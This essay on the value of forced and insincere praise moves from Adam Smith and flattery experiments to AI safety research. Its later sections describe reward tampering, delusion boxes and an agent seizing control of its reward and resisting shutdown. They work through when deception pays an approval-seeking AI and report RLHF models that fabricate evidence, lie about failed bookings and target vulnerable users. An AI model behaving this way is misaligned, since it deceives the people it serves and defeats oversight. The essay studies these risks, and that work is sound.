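In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (first published in 1759), Adam Smith argues that even sincere praise from free people whom a ruler respects gives him little pleasure if he knows he doesn't deserve it.

Smith distinguishes the desire for praise from the desire to be praiseworthy. He thinks people naturally have both, and that the second doesn't simply grow out of the first. Someone who praises us for something we didn't do "applauds not us, but another person". Such praise ought to embarrass us, because it reminds us of what we should have done.

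Smith traces the second desire to our admiration for people who behave well, which makes us want to be admirable in the same way. To find out whether we are, we have to judge our own conduct as if we were an impartial spectator, someone who knows the facts and has no stake in the matter. Praise from other people is welcome because it seems to confirm this judgement, but a person who never receives it can still be content with having deserved it. Smith had heard that the public neglected Isaac Newton's great work on physics for several years, and he doubted that this had disturbed Newton's peace of mind for even a quarter of an hour.

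This argument, unlike Hiero's, applies to propaganda. Residents who thank their mayor for a hospital that the national government paid for are free and sincere, so Hiero's objection doesn't apply to their praise. But if Smith is right, the mayor shouldn't enjoy their thanks much, because he knows who paid. That depends on whether he is honest with himself. If he has persuaded himself that he got the hospital built by making a few phone calls, he can enjoy their thanks as much as if he had earned them.

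Smith also thinks people depend more on others' opinions when they are unsure of their own merit. Mathematicians can check a proof, so they tend to be calm about its public reception, while poets have no such test and are anxious for good reviews. Smith says the French playwright Jean Racine was so upset by the reception of *Phèdre*, his finest tragedy, that he decided to stop writing for the stage.

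Nero's singing was also a matter of taste, which may help explain his fear of the judges. Governing isn't much easier to assess. A president often can't tell whether the economy grew because of his policies or despite them, so on Smith's account he should crave other people's opinions and be easily swayed by them.

### People who enjoy praise they haven't earned

Smith admits that many people enjoy unearned praise. A liar entertains a dinner party with adventures he never had, and a man with no rank puts on the airs of a nobleman. Both are pleased by the admiration they think they are getting. Smith explains that they never consider how they would look if their audience knew the truth. They see themselves as they believe the audience sees them, so in effect the spectator they imagine is deceived too.

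He calls such people weak and superficial, and says that the desire to deserve praise seems stronger in "every well-formed mind". This makes his view hard to test, since anyone who enjoys false praise can be called badly formed. He does acknowledge that experience shows how common these vices are.

Smith compares seeking praise to fighting a lawsuit. A man who bribes all the judges may win his case, but he can't learn from the verdict whether he was in the right. Smith says that if people wanted praise only as proof that they deserved it, they would never cheat to get it. But he concedes that they also want it for its own sake, so even men "very much above the common level" have used unfair means to get it.

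He gives the example of Racine, who with the poet Boileau led a literary faction that tried to damage its rivals' reputations. In England, the essayist Joseph Addison led a small group that tried to hold back the young Alexander Pope. These were some of the best writers of their time and deserved much of the praise they got. They presumably wanted to write well, but they also tried to influence how they and their rivals were judged.

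Smith also thinks blame hurts more than praise pleases. Racine often told his son that the most trivial criticism had caused him more pain than the highest praise had given him pleasure. If that is typical, a ruler may have a reason to frighten people out of criticizing him even if he discounts forced praise completely.

In the invented town of 1,000 adults described earlier, half support the ruler. Suppose praise pleases him only in proportion to how much it raises his confidence that the speaker is a supporter, with a rise of 100 percentage points counting as one unit of pleasure. Without threats, 550 people praise him, and each is 82% likely to be a supporter, up from 50%, so their praise gives him 175 units. Under threat, 970 people praise him, but each is only about one point more likely to be a supporter, so their praise gives him only 10 units.

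But he also notices who keeps quiet. In the town without threats, 450 people say nothing, and each of them is now only 11% likely to be a supporter. If losing confidence in someone hurts him as much as gaining it pleases him, their silence lowers his satisfaction by 175 units, compared with 10 units for the 30 people who keep quiet under threat.

| | Without threats | Under threat |
|---|---|---|
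| Pleasure from people who praise him | 175 | 10 |
| Pain from people who keep quiet | −175 | −10 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |
| Total if pain counts double | −175 | −10 |

So if blame hurts him twice as much as praise pleases him, he is better off in the frightened town. He can know that the cheering is worthless and still prefer it to finding out what people think. Hiero would say that the ruler imagines their bad opinion anyway. That may be true of a ruler who is sure that everyone hates him, but an uncertain one can avoid a lot of pain by not finding out.

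### Experiments with insincere praise

In *Sincere praise and flattery*, Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues (2023) used brain scans to try to measure how much pleasure people get from praise they know to be empty. They recruited 34 students at Tohoku University in Japan and analysed the results of 31.

In each round, a student saw a screen of letters and had to decide quickly whether there was a T among the Ls. A cartoon face then commented on the answer. One face gave sincere praise, saying "Excellent! Nice" after a fast correct answer and "Excellent! But slow" after a slow one. A second face, in a different colour, flattered the student by saying "Excellent! Nice" after any correct answer, however slow. A third showed only a row of Xs. The students had 90 practice rounds to learn which face was which, followed by 144 rounds in the scanner.

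In one of the five reward-related brain areas the researchers examined, the right nucleus accumbens, sincere praise produced more activity than flattery did. The students said sincere praise made them happier than flattery, even though it included a complaint about half the time. They also said flattery made them happier than the row of Xs. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about wanting praise had a weaker preference for the sincere face over the flatterer's.

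These results fit the idea that people value insincere praise less than sincere praise but still value it. The brain evidence is weak. Neither kind of praise differed clearly from the Xs in any of the five areas, and a search of the whole brain found no difference between sincere praise and flattery. The students may also have preferred the sincere face because it gave them useful information about their speed. The flatterer was also a cartoon with nothing to gain, unlike a courtier who wants a job.

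Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta (2010) studied flattery with an obvious motive. Participants read a leaflet in which a department store complimented their fashion sense, though it had never met them and plainly wanted their money. According to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where the two worked, some participants had only five seconds to answer each question about the store, while others had no time limit. Those who had to hurry thought much better of the store and found it much more sincere.

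Chan and Sengupta explain that flattery automatically produces a good feeling, which people correct for when they have time to think about the motive. The correction doesn't remove the feeling. In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the store that had flattered them and one for a store that hadn't. The flattering store's coupon was chosen by 54% of those who decided immediately and 80% of those who decided three days later. Apparently the later group had stopped correcting for the good feeling but still had it.

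In a third experiment, reading about the store's drawbacks, such as high prices, lowered participants' considered opinion of it but not their automatic one. The only thing that helped was having people write about one of their own good qualities before they saw the leaflet. Flattery then had no noticeable effect on them, perhaps because it meets a need to feel good about oneself that they had already met. If so, an insecure ruler should be more susceptible than one who has real achievements to think about, which is close to what Smith says about poets and mathematicians.

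Choosing a coupon doesn't show that someone enjoyed a compliment, but the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* says that people who received insincere compliments also felt better about themselves.

Praise can please people even when no one is there to admire them. In *Silicon sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people work on a task with a computer. The computer praised some for their work, gave others praise they knew was unrelated to it, and gave the rest neutral feedback. The second group felt better and liked the computer more than the neutral-feedback group did, and responded much like the group that received sincere praise. Fujiwara and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that a computer's flattery can make people as willing to do a task as its sincere praise does. The study was small, and computers that spoke to people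 were a novelty in 1997.

### Praise from AI models

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how people respond to sycophancy.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each described a real conflict from their lives to an AI model and discussed it for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People told they were justified rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right than the others, and they were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they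 would use it again.

Most of these participants seem not to have noticed that the praise was false, so they weren't knowingly enjoying it as false praise. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that people called the affirming model "objective", "fair" and "free from bias" about as often as they did the critical one. Like a ruler whose propaganda has convinced everyone, including himself, they had no reason to discount the model's praise.

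The experiment also compared approval with disapproval, because Cheng and colleagues found that people tended to read neutral answers as mildly approving. People unsurprisingly preferred a model that took their side to one that condemned them, but they rated the critical model only slightly lower, which is perhaps more surprising.

Another of the experiments tested whether doubting the source of a reply protects people from being swayed by it. Its 801 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that some believed came from a person and others from an AI. Those who believed an AI had written it trusted it less and thought it was of lower quality, but an affirming reply made both groups equally sure that they were in the right.

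A more direct warning doesn't seem to help much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels with no label. One told people only that they were talking to an AI, another said that the AI was sycophantic, and the third also described the effect this could have on them. The labels changed people's opinion of the AI and made them less dependent on it. But no label made people meaningfully less convinced that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship.

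People sometimes discount what an AI says. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people became about 13 points more supportive of a policy, on a 100-point scale, after talking with a chatbot. Labelling it as an AI made no real difference, though nearly 98% of people remembered the label. Telling them it was trying to persuade them did reduce its effect. An argument about a policy may be easier to resist than a compliment about oneself, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that.

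### Whether power makes people more suspicious

Powerful people have more reason than most to wonder why others are nice to them. In *How power corrupts relationships* (2012), Ena Inesi, Deborah Gruenfeld and Adam Galinsky report five studies of how power affects people's response to favours. In some, they gave participants a senior role or got them to think about power, then asked about favours someone had done for them or might do. Participants with more power were more likely to think the other person had a selfish motive. They also felt less grateful, trusted the other person less and were less keen to return the favour. Another study, of married couples, treated the higher earner as the more powerful spouse. Higher earners tended to be less committed to the marriage, partly because they were more cynical about their spouse's kindness.

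This supports Hiero's claim that a tyrant can never be confident that anyone loves him. It also shows a drawback of suspicion, since a powerful person who doubts every favour will doubt the sincere ones too.

Park and colleagues' study of chief executives seems to conflict with this, because the executives who received the most flattery were more overconfident. Both findings could be right. A favour can make an executive wonder what the other person wants in return, while a compliment on a clever strategy sounds like an observation. She might also recognise that flattery is insincere and still be affected by it, as Chan and Sengupta's shoppers were. For example, she could suspect that her deputy wants a promotion, but a few days later remember only that people admired her plan.

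### How far the comparison with wireheading holds

Together, the experiments suggest that people enjoy praise less when they know it doesn't depend on what they did. But they still enjoy it a little, and it can keep influencing them after they have decided to ignore it. The reward from the rat's electrode isn't reduced in this way, so forced praise is less satisfying than the comparison with wireheading suggests.

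No experiment has tested rulers who receive praise from people they have frightened. The participants in the existing studies were students playing a letter game, shoppers reading a leaflet or people describing a quarrel to a chatbot. They had not forced anyone to praise them, and the praise lasted only minutes. A dictator might discount praise more than they did because he ordered it, or less after thirty years of hearing almost nothing else.

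How much a ruler discounts praise probably depends on how he obtained it. The discount should be largest when he can see soldiers among the seats, as at Nero's games. If he has paid for the praise indirectly, through jobs and contracts, he has to remember to suspect each person who praises him. When propaganda succeeds, the people praising him are sincere, so only Smith's discount remains, and that depends on his admitting to himself that he has misled them.

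A ruler who finds forced praise much less satisfying than sincere praise won't necessarily behave better. He could try to earn sincere praise, as Simonides and Kojève hoped, but he could also demand more forced praise to make up for its poor quality, or switch to a method that is harder to see through. For example, if he can't enjoy applause he has ordered, he might tell an aide that he hopes the hall will be full and enthusiastic, and then avoid asking how the aide arranged it.

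## How an approval-seeking AI could manipulate or fake human reactions

Suppose a town puts an AI system in charge of its buses. Every month, residents rate the service from 0 to 10, and the average rating is the system's reward. The system uses reinforcement learning, so it tries out actions, observes the reward that follows and comes to favour the actions that bring more. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, an AI researcher, describes what might be the ultimate use of this method. A person sits at a computer saying how happy they are with the world, and an AI tries to make the world better according to that person.

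The bus system could earn a high rating by running the buses on time. It could also fill in the survey itself, mislead residents by publishing punctuality figures that leave out cancelled buses, or pressure them by cutting services to streets that gave low ratings. If it could talk to people through an app, it might gradually persuade them that a forty-minute wait is normal, so that they sincerely give the system a 9.

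The reward is a number, so a 9 earned by running buses on time has the same effect on the system as a 9 it typed in itself. A weak system will probably still run the buses because it can't do much else, but a more capable one could either run the buses or type in the 9.

### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), by Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, divides wireheading into an "easy" problem and a "hard" one. The easy problem is that an agent may tamper with its own reward function, the rule that turns events into reward.

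Suppose the bus system's reward function calculates a score from how long passengers wait, not from residents' opinions. A system that predicts its future scores and chooses the plan with the highest prediction has a reason to edit the function so that it always gives a 10, since no timetable could score higher. The solution is to make the system judge every plan by the reward function it has now. Editing the function wouldn't shorten waiting times, so that plan would get a low score. Demski calls a system that works this way an observation-utility agent.

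People often make decisions like this. Hibbard explains in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that he doesn't become a meth addict because he can foresee that the drug would stop him valuing his health and his wife. Since he values both now, the plan looks bad to him.

But the solution works only if programmers can write down what they want. Nobody has a formula for whether a town is satisfied, so the reward function has to refer to people's judgement. The hard problem is that a capable system may be able to manipulate that judgement. If the present function amounts to "residents approve", a plan to deceive the residents scores well even if the system never edits the function. Flattery, threats and propaganda are all forms of this problem, whereas the rat with the electrode illustrates the easy one.

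Designers could penalise each kind of manipulation they think of. Demski doubts this would be enough, because they would have to foresee every trick while the system kept getting smarter and the penalties stayed the same. Designers could also have a person correct the reward function whenever the system exploits a flaw in it. But *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) points out that the system can then gain by manipulating that person, since their feedback determines what it is rewarded for. Another proposal is the approval-directed agent, which chooses the plan its overseer would approve of now and so should reject a plan to brainwash that overseer.

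### The delusion box

An agent can also leave its reward function and its judges alone and falsify the information that reaches it. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), describe this mathematically using an imaginary device they call a delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to change it:

*what the agent observes = d(what the world sends)*

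Here *d* is the agent's program. At first it changes nothing, so the agent sees the world as it is.

Ring and Orseau consider four idealised agents. The first is a reinforcement learner whose reward, between 0 and 1, is part of what it observes, so it programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. The second judges from its observations whether it has reached its goal, so it feeds itself observations that indicate success. The third tries to predict its next observation, so it uses the box to make its observations repetitive. Only the fourth, which tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing from observations it has fabricated.

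The reinforcement learner doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability that it does, and *r* the average reward the agent expects if there is a box but it doesn't use it. Trying the box is worth at least *P*, even if the agent gets nothing when there is no box. Ignoring the box is worth at most *P × r + (1 − P)*, even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without one. So the agent will use the box, at the latest, when

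*P > 1 / (2 − r)*

If honest work brings in *r* = 0.5, being 67% sure that the box exists is enough for the agent to switch to fabrication. If *r* is 0.9, the figure rises to 91%. An agent that does well honestly has less to gain from fabrication, but it will still switch once it is sure enough that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement learner to a drug user, but one that can still reason and receive information about the world. Skorobutov says Russian state television made special news programmes for Putin, which would have left him less well informed, whereas this agent could know exactly how much people hated it and still receive the reward for their approval.

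If an AI that runs a bus system gives itself perfect scores and stops running buses, people might want to switch it off. That would end its rewards, so it would have a reason to stop them even though it no longer needs their approval. Ring and Orseau argue that once other parties can alter the agent's program, a reinforcement learner with a "delusion box", which lets it fake its own inputs, behaves like an agent whose only purpose is to survive. Their goal-seeking agent might first look for safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. They show the result for the reinforcement learner only in a simple case, and their agents are mathematical ideals that no real computer could run. Still, the reasoning doesn't seem to depend on those details.

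Hibbard proposes defining an agent's goals in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations, and gives examples of such agents that don't choose to delude themselves. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a system that learns to build bridges. If it judges success by what its camera shows, it can play itself a video of a bridge going up. It will recognise that there is a screen in front of the camera and no bridge if it consults its model of the world instead.

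This is an improvement, but the system still has to learn what "building a bridge" means from examples that people have labelled. Another meaning, "whatever people labelled as building a bridge", fits those examples at least as well. More examples don't help, because people have to label those too.

### Why an advanced agent might seize control of its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a similar ambiguity could lead to disaster. Its example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. No human judge is involved, so nobody can be mistaken or bribed. A camera reads the number and passes it to an AI as its reward.

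After a period of training, two explanations fit everything the AI has observed. Its reward might depend on the number on the box, as the designers intended, or on the number the camera sees. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would find out which is correct and then act on the answer. They make six assumptions, which are roughly these:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for where its reward comes from.
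- It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it will test an explanation if the answer is worth more than the test costs.
- It doesn't dismiss the camera explanation from the start.
- It can find a cheap way to test the two explanations.
- If no theoretical argument rules out its taking lasting control of the reward, it can probably find a way to do so.
- It can beat less capable agents, including people, in a contest for that control.

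To test the explanations, the AI could put a sheet of paper with a "1" on it between the box and the camera. If it then receives a reward of 1, the camera explanation is right. Its best plan is then to keep a high number in front of the camera for as long as possible and to stop anyone from interfering. Because making the camera safer would always help a little, the AI would keep using resources to protect it. Cohen mentions comets as one danger it might guard against. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* says that such an agent would outcompete people for energy, leaving none for things like growing food.

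The designers might try pressing a button to tell the AI that rewards from the sheet of paper don't count. But Cohen says the AI could then adopt a slightly longer explanation, in which its reward is the number the camera records when nobody is pressing the button.

The same reasoning applies to approval. Suppose a chatbot learns that it is rewarded when a user says "perfect, that's great". It has to detect those words through a physical device, such as a microphone, so it could gain by controlling what the microphone picks up.

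Some of the assumptions can fail. Cohen thinks a program that has only ever played chess would assume that reward comes from winning. The alternative, that reward comes from the recorded result, is far more complicated because the program would have to work out that it is on a planet with a computer that records the results of chess games. But an AI that runs a bus network already has to know about computers, cameras and surveys, so it needs little extra knowledge to consider that its reward comes from what they record.

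### The objection that trained agents need not want reward

The main objection is that training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward. In the interview with Cohen, Hear This Idea's host discusses a version of this from the AI researcher Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, and compares training to breeding dogs. A breeder could breed from the dog in each litter that was best at some task. After many generations the dogs would be very good at the task, but none of them would need to know that anyone was selecting them, or want to be selected.

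Cohen replies that this works for narrow tasks but not for an agent that has to learn new ones. He imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another and gets 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out early what counts as success in each game, using something it observes, such as the score, as evidence. It can then interfere with that evidence.

This shows that a versatile agent has to pay attention to signs of success, but not that it will value them for their own sake. A person learning a board game watches the score to find out what the game rewards, but she may not feel that she has won if she secretly moves her own counter. Cohen accepts that an agent would do the real task if it were firmly convinced that reward comes from doing it. So the disagreement is mostly about how often training produces such agents, which theory alone probably can't settle.

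Humans are another possible counterexample. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't try to have as many as they can. Cohen thinks this is because evolution is slow and can only test traits in the world as it is. It hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training program, by contrast, could test an AI in millions of simulated situations, including ones that have never happened, and quickly remove tendencies that reduce its reward.

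Even if Turner's objection is right, it is a weaker argument against the risk of manipulation than against the risk of the delusion box. Training might make the bus system pursue whatever usually came just before its reward, which could be punctual buses but could also be high ratings or contented residents. A system that pursued high ratings might deceive everyone in town even if it did not pursue the reward signal itself.

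### A superintelligence that wants admiration

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers an AI that wants approval in a more human way. He asks what would happen if programmers gave something like Approval Reward to a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI whose learning and motivation work much like a human brain's. He presents some of the arguments as an imagined debate between a pessimist and an optimist.

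The pessimist thinks that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would pursue admiration by brainwashing people "into adoring fans". It would then alter their brains so that they could feel more adulation than any human ever has. Altering their brains makes sense if the AI's reward grows with the strength of people's feelings, because an ordinary brain can only adore someone so much.

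Altering people's brains to make them admire an AI would be an extreme form of propaganda, and their admiration would be sincere. A ruler's subjects might turn against him if they learned all the facts, but these people could know everything about the AI, including what it had done to their brains, and still adore it.

Byrnes doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, since his optimist argues that Approval Reward also leads people to take pride in their virtues. It is also uncertain whether powerful AIs will have such a drive, and *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* describes two camps that make opposite predictions. But an AI that didn't want admiration could have the same reason to brainwash people if its reward depended on their ratings.

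### Short-term and long-term approval

An AI that cares only about approval in the near future has most to gain from flattery and other small deceptions. Byrnes gives the example of asking an AI for a plan to make superintelligence safe. An AI that wants to please its questioners in the short term will try to give a convincing plan, whether or not the plan would work. He points out that experts disagree about such plans all the time, so people evidently find incorrect ones convincing.

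Byrnes also suspects that an AI would find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest. People react immediately to how someone seems, but they may take years to discover a lie, or never discover it.

An AI that wants people to be pleased with it in the long term has a reason to be more careful about small lies, since people might eventually find out. Byrnes still thinks this goal is worse than wanting short-term approval. If the AI could take over the world and brainwash everyone, it would never face their disapproval again, and a few months of anger first would hardly matter.

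Cohen therefore recommends making AIs short-sighted if people insist on building advanced reinforcement learners. An AI that cared only about its rewards over the next hour might manipulate the person giving them, perhaps by saying false things that sound true. He says this "seems bad, but not a disaster", because the AI would have no reason to make that person do anything after the hour ended. He has also proposed shutting the person in a sealed room with the AI until the session ends, which would confine the damage to that person's brain.

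The time limit has to be secure too. If a timer ends the session, an AI might be able to prolong its rewards by breaking the timer. So Cohen says designers should consider how long that would take, which may be much less time than seizing power would.

### When deception pays

A simple example shows how an AI's behaviour could change as it becomes more powerful, even if its goals stay the same. Suppose honest work on a task earns it 6 units of approval. Deception earns 9 if nobody finds out, but costs the AI 20 if someone does. If *p* is the chance of exposure, deception earns on average:

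*9 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 9 − 29p*

This is more than 6 when *p* is below 3/29, or about 10%.

| Chance of exposure | Average result of deception | Result of honest work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 6 |
| 10% | 6.1 | 6 |
| 5% | 7.6 | 6 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 6 |

An AI that maximised its average approval would be honest while its overseers had a 20% chance of catching a deception. If it then learned which records they checked, or gained the ability to edit those records, that chance might fall to 5%. It would start deceiving them even though its goal had not changed, because it had been honest only when honesty brought more approval. Good behaviour under close supervision is therefore weak evidence of how such a system would behave with more power.

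Power can also reduce the punishment for being exposed. If the AI's overseers depended on it so much that they could take away only 2 units as punishment, the AI would do better on average by deceiving them whenever the chance of exposure was below 3/11, or about 27%.

Byrnes's pessimist says a sufficiently capable AI could find deceptions that would almost certainly never be discovered. Making the AI more afraid of getting caught wouldn't solve this. Byrnes expects a ruthless but cautious AI would wait until it had a very good plan.

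The example can also show why caring about the long term encourages control. Suppose the AI expects to do 100 more tasks after this one, earning 6 units for each, and that if exposed it would lose those 600 units as well as the 20. A single lie would gain it 3 units but put more than 600 at risk, so it would lie only if the chance of exposure was below about 0.5%.

But suppose it could also try to take permanent control of the ratings, which would earn it 10 units for this task and each of the next 100. Success would be worth 1,010 units, compared with 606 for honest work. If failure carried the same penalty as exposure, the attempt would be worthwhile with a 61% chance of success. An AI that cared only about the present task would need an 87% chance, because success would earn it only 10 units. So the far-sighted AI would tell fewer small lies but would be more willing to risk trying to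 take control.

### Where the comparison with rulers breaks down

Rulers can censor the news and rewrite textbooks, but they can rarely design their subjects' minds. Even China's new politics textbooks persuaded only a small share of students, and people keep memories, friends and interests that a ruler didn't give them. The superintelligence that Byrnes's pessimist imagines could alter the brain directly, so these obstacles wouldn't necessarily limit it. Nobody knows whether an AI could do this, but the limits of human propaganda are not good evidence that it couldn't.

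An AI may also lack the suspicion that makes false praise less satisfying to people. The ruler of the invented town of 1,000 adults got little pleasure from forced praise, because he knew that frightened people would praise him whatever they thought. A system whose reward was the number of people cheering would get a reward of 970 in the frightened town and 550 in the free one, so it would have a reason to threaten people.

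Designers could try to make the system discount suspect praise, for example praise from people it had pressured. A brain-like AGI with Approval Reward might already do something similar. But a system that got little reward from forced praise would have more reason to change what people sincerely felt, and no test of sincerity would detect this, because brainwashed admirers would mean their praise.

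Developers also have more influence over what an AI finds rewarding than subjects usually have over what their ruler does. They choose what to reward in an AI, and Byrnes thinks they could choose whose approval a brain-like AGI would care about. They can also put a system in thousands of test situations and retrain it if it lies. That gives them a chance to catch manipulation while the system is still too weak to stop them, unless it behaves well only because it expects to be caught.

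## What AI systems trained on human approval have done

Researchers have already caught AI systems misleading the people who rate them. These systems were far weaker than the superintelligence Byrnes's pessimist imagines, and most could do little except write text. But nobody had tried to make them deceptive, so they give some idea of what ordinary training can produce.

### How ratings train a chatbot

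A chatbot starts as a language model that predicts text, and its developers then use ratings to adjust it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives the model a prompt, scores its responses, and adjusts it slightly to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Users can supply some of the scores by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People can't rate every response, so developers often collect human ratings for some and train a second program, the reward model, to predict how people would rate the rest. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

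Training on human approval doesn't give a chatbot an innate approval drive. People's brains reward them when they think others are pleased with them, and they come to want others to be pleased. A thumbs-up only changes some numbers in the model, so that it writes a little differently next time. The model may end up agreeing with everyone because agreeable answers scored well, even if nothing in it represents what people think of it. Training on approval could produce a desire for approval, but flattery alone isn't evidence that it has.

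### Making wrong answers convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people. The training score is usually designed to match the judgement of someone in a hurry, who may accept a wrong answer because it looks correct.

In one task, a model read a passage of several thousand words, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In another, a model wrote programs to solve difficult puzzles. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell when people were wrong. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. They paid the evaluators more for correct judgements. The evaluators didn't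 know whether they were judging a model from before or after the training.

Wen and colleagues ran the reading task with two reward models. They trained a specialised one on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

| | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
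|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the training, evaluators approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. The evaluators in the first row were wrong more than half the time, so they would have done better to choose between the two answers by flipping a coin.

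The models misled people in several ways. Before the training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which was easy to spot. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. To support one wrong answer, about the economics of academic publishing, it made up a passage full of statistics. The evaluator agreed with it and gave the statistics as a reason.

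The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on running a few tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the missed errors.

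Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human ratings to train the programming model on them, so they rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this method because a pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests. The model's score on these tests correlated with people's judgements almost as well as those judgements correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63). But the score is still a stand-in for approval, so the reading results are more direct evidence about training on human judgement.

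Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct work. These models improved at the tasks, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from rewarding work that looks right, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The models affected the loop between conduct and reward by changing what the evaluators knew. The evaluators' approval was sincere, like that of the parents who read the head teacher's newsletter. A developer who measured progress by human ratings would have concluded that the models had improved.

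It may also be hard to catch this by looking inside the model. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. When researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code in response to a secret signal, the detector scored 99.3% at spotting that code (guessing scores 50%). It did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

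These were small models, and the evaluators had only a few minutes for each judgement. Today's best models would get most of the questions right, so they could more often win approval without bluffing. But people now ask models much harder questions, and often can't check the answers even with plenty of time.

### Finding the people who can be manipulated

Wen and colleagues' models had no information about individual evaluators, so they could only learn tricks that worked on people in general. A chatbot can get such information from its conversation with a user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Experiments on real users would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so other language models simulated the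 users and their ratings.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and mostly gave harmless answers. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it to write more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

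Some of the simulated users wanted a therapist's support for something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. They gave the chatbot good ratings when it supported them, and it learned to encourage them. Others asked about politics, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion their question implied, however extreme.

Another group of users asked the chatbot to book things like flights. The booking software returned an error that the users couldn't see, and they tended to give the chatbot bad ratings if it mentioned the error. So the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

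The last group of simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could lead them to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead. In this case the chatbot was changing what users did, because those who went ahead gave better ratings. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

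### Targeting one user in fifty

In those experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Many real people would presumably rate a therapist higher for telling them a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most were independent and rewarded good advice. The rest rewarded encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot.

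Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sensible advice. It didn't need hints that a user was gullible, because it could learn to tell the two groups apart by other differences.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, of whom 98 give a thumbs up only for good advice and two only for encouragement. Giving everyone good advice earns 98 thumbs up. A chatbot that can tell the users apart earns all 100 by giving those two encouragement instead. The gain from exploiting them is small, but the ratings include no penalty for it.

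This kind of targeting is hard to detect, because someone who checks a random sample of conversations will see mostly good advice. Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Even the chatbots trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as before training. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference in its scores.

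### What the safeguards did

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. In one, they added standard safety examples of good and bad answers to the training data. The chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. But it did better on the public tests, so a developer who relied on them might have thought the problem was solved.

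In the other, they had a second AI model read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data, whatever rating the user had given. This often reduced the harm, though no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Users may never notice this kind of manipulation, whereas someone who is falsely told that a flight is booked will eventually discover there is no ticket.

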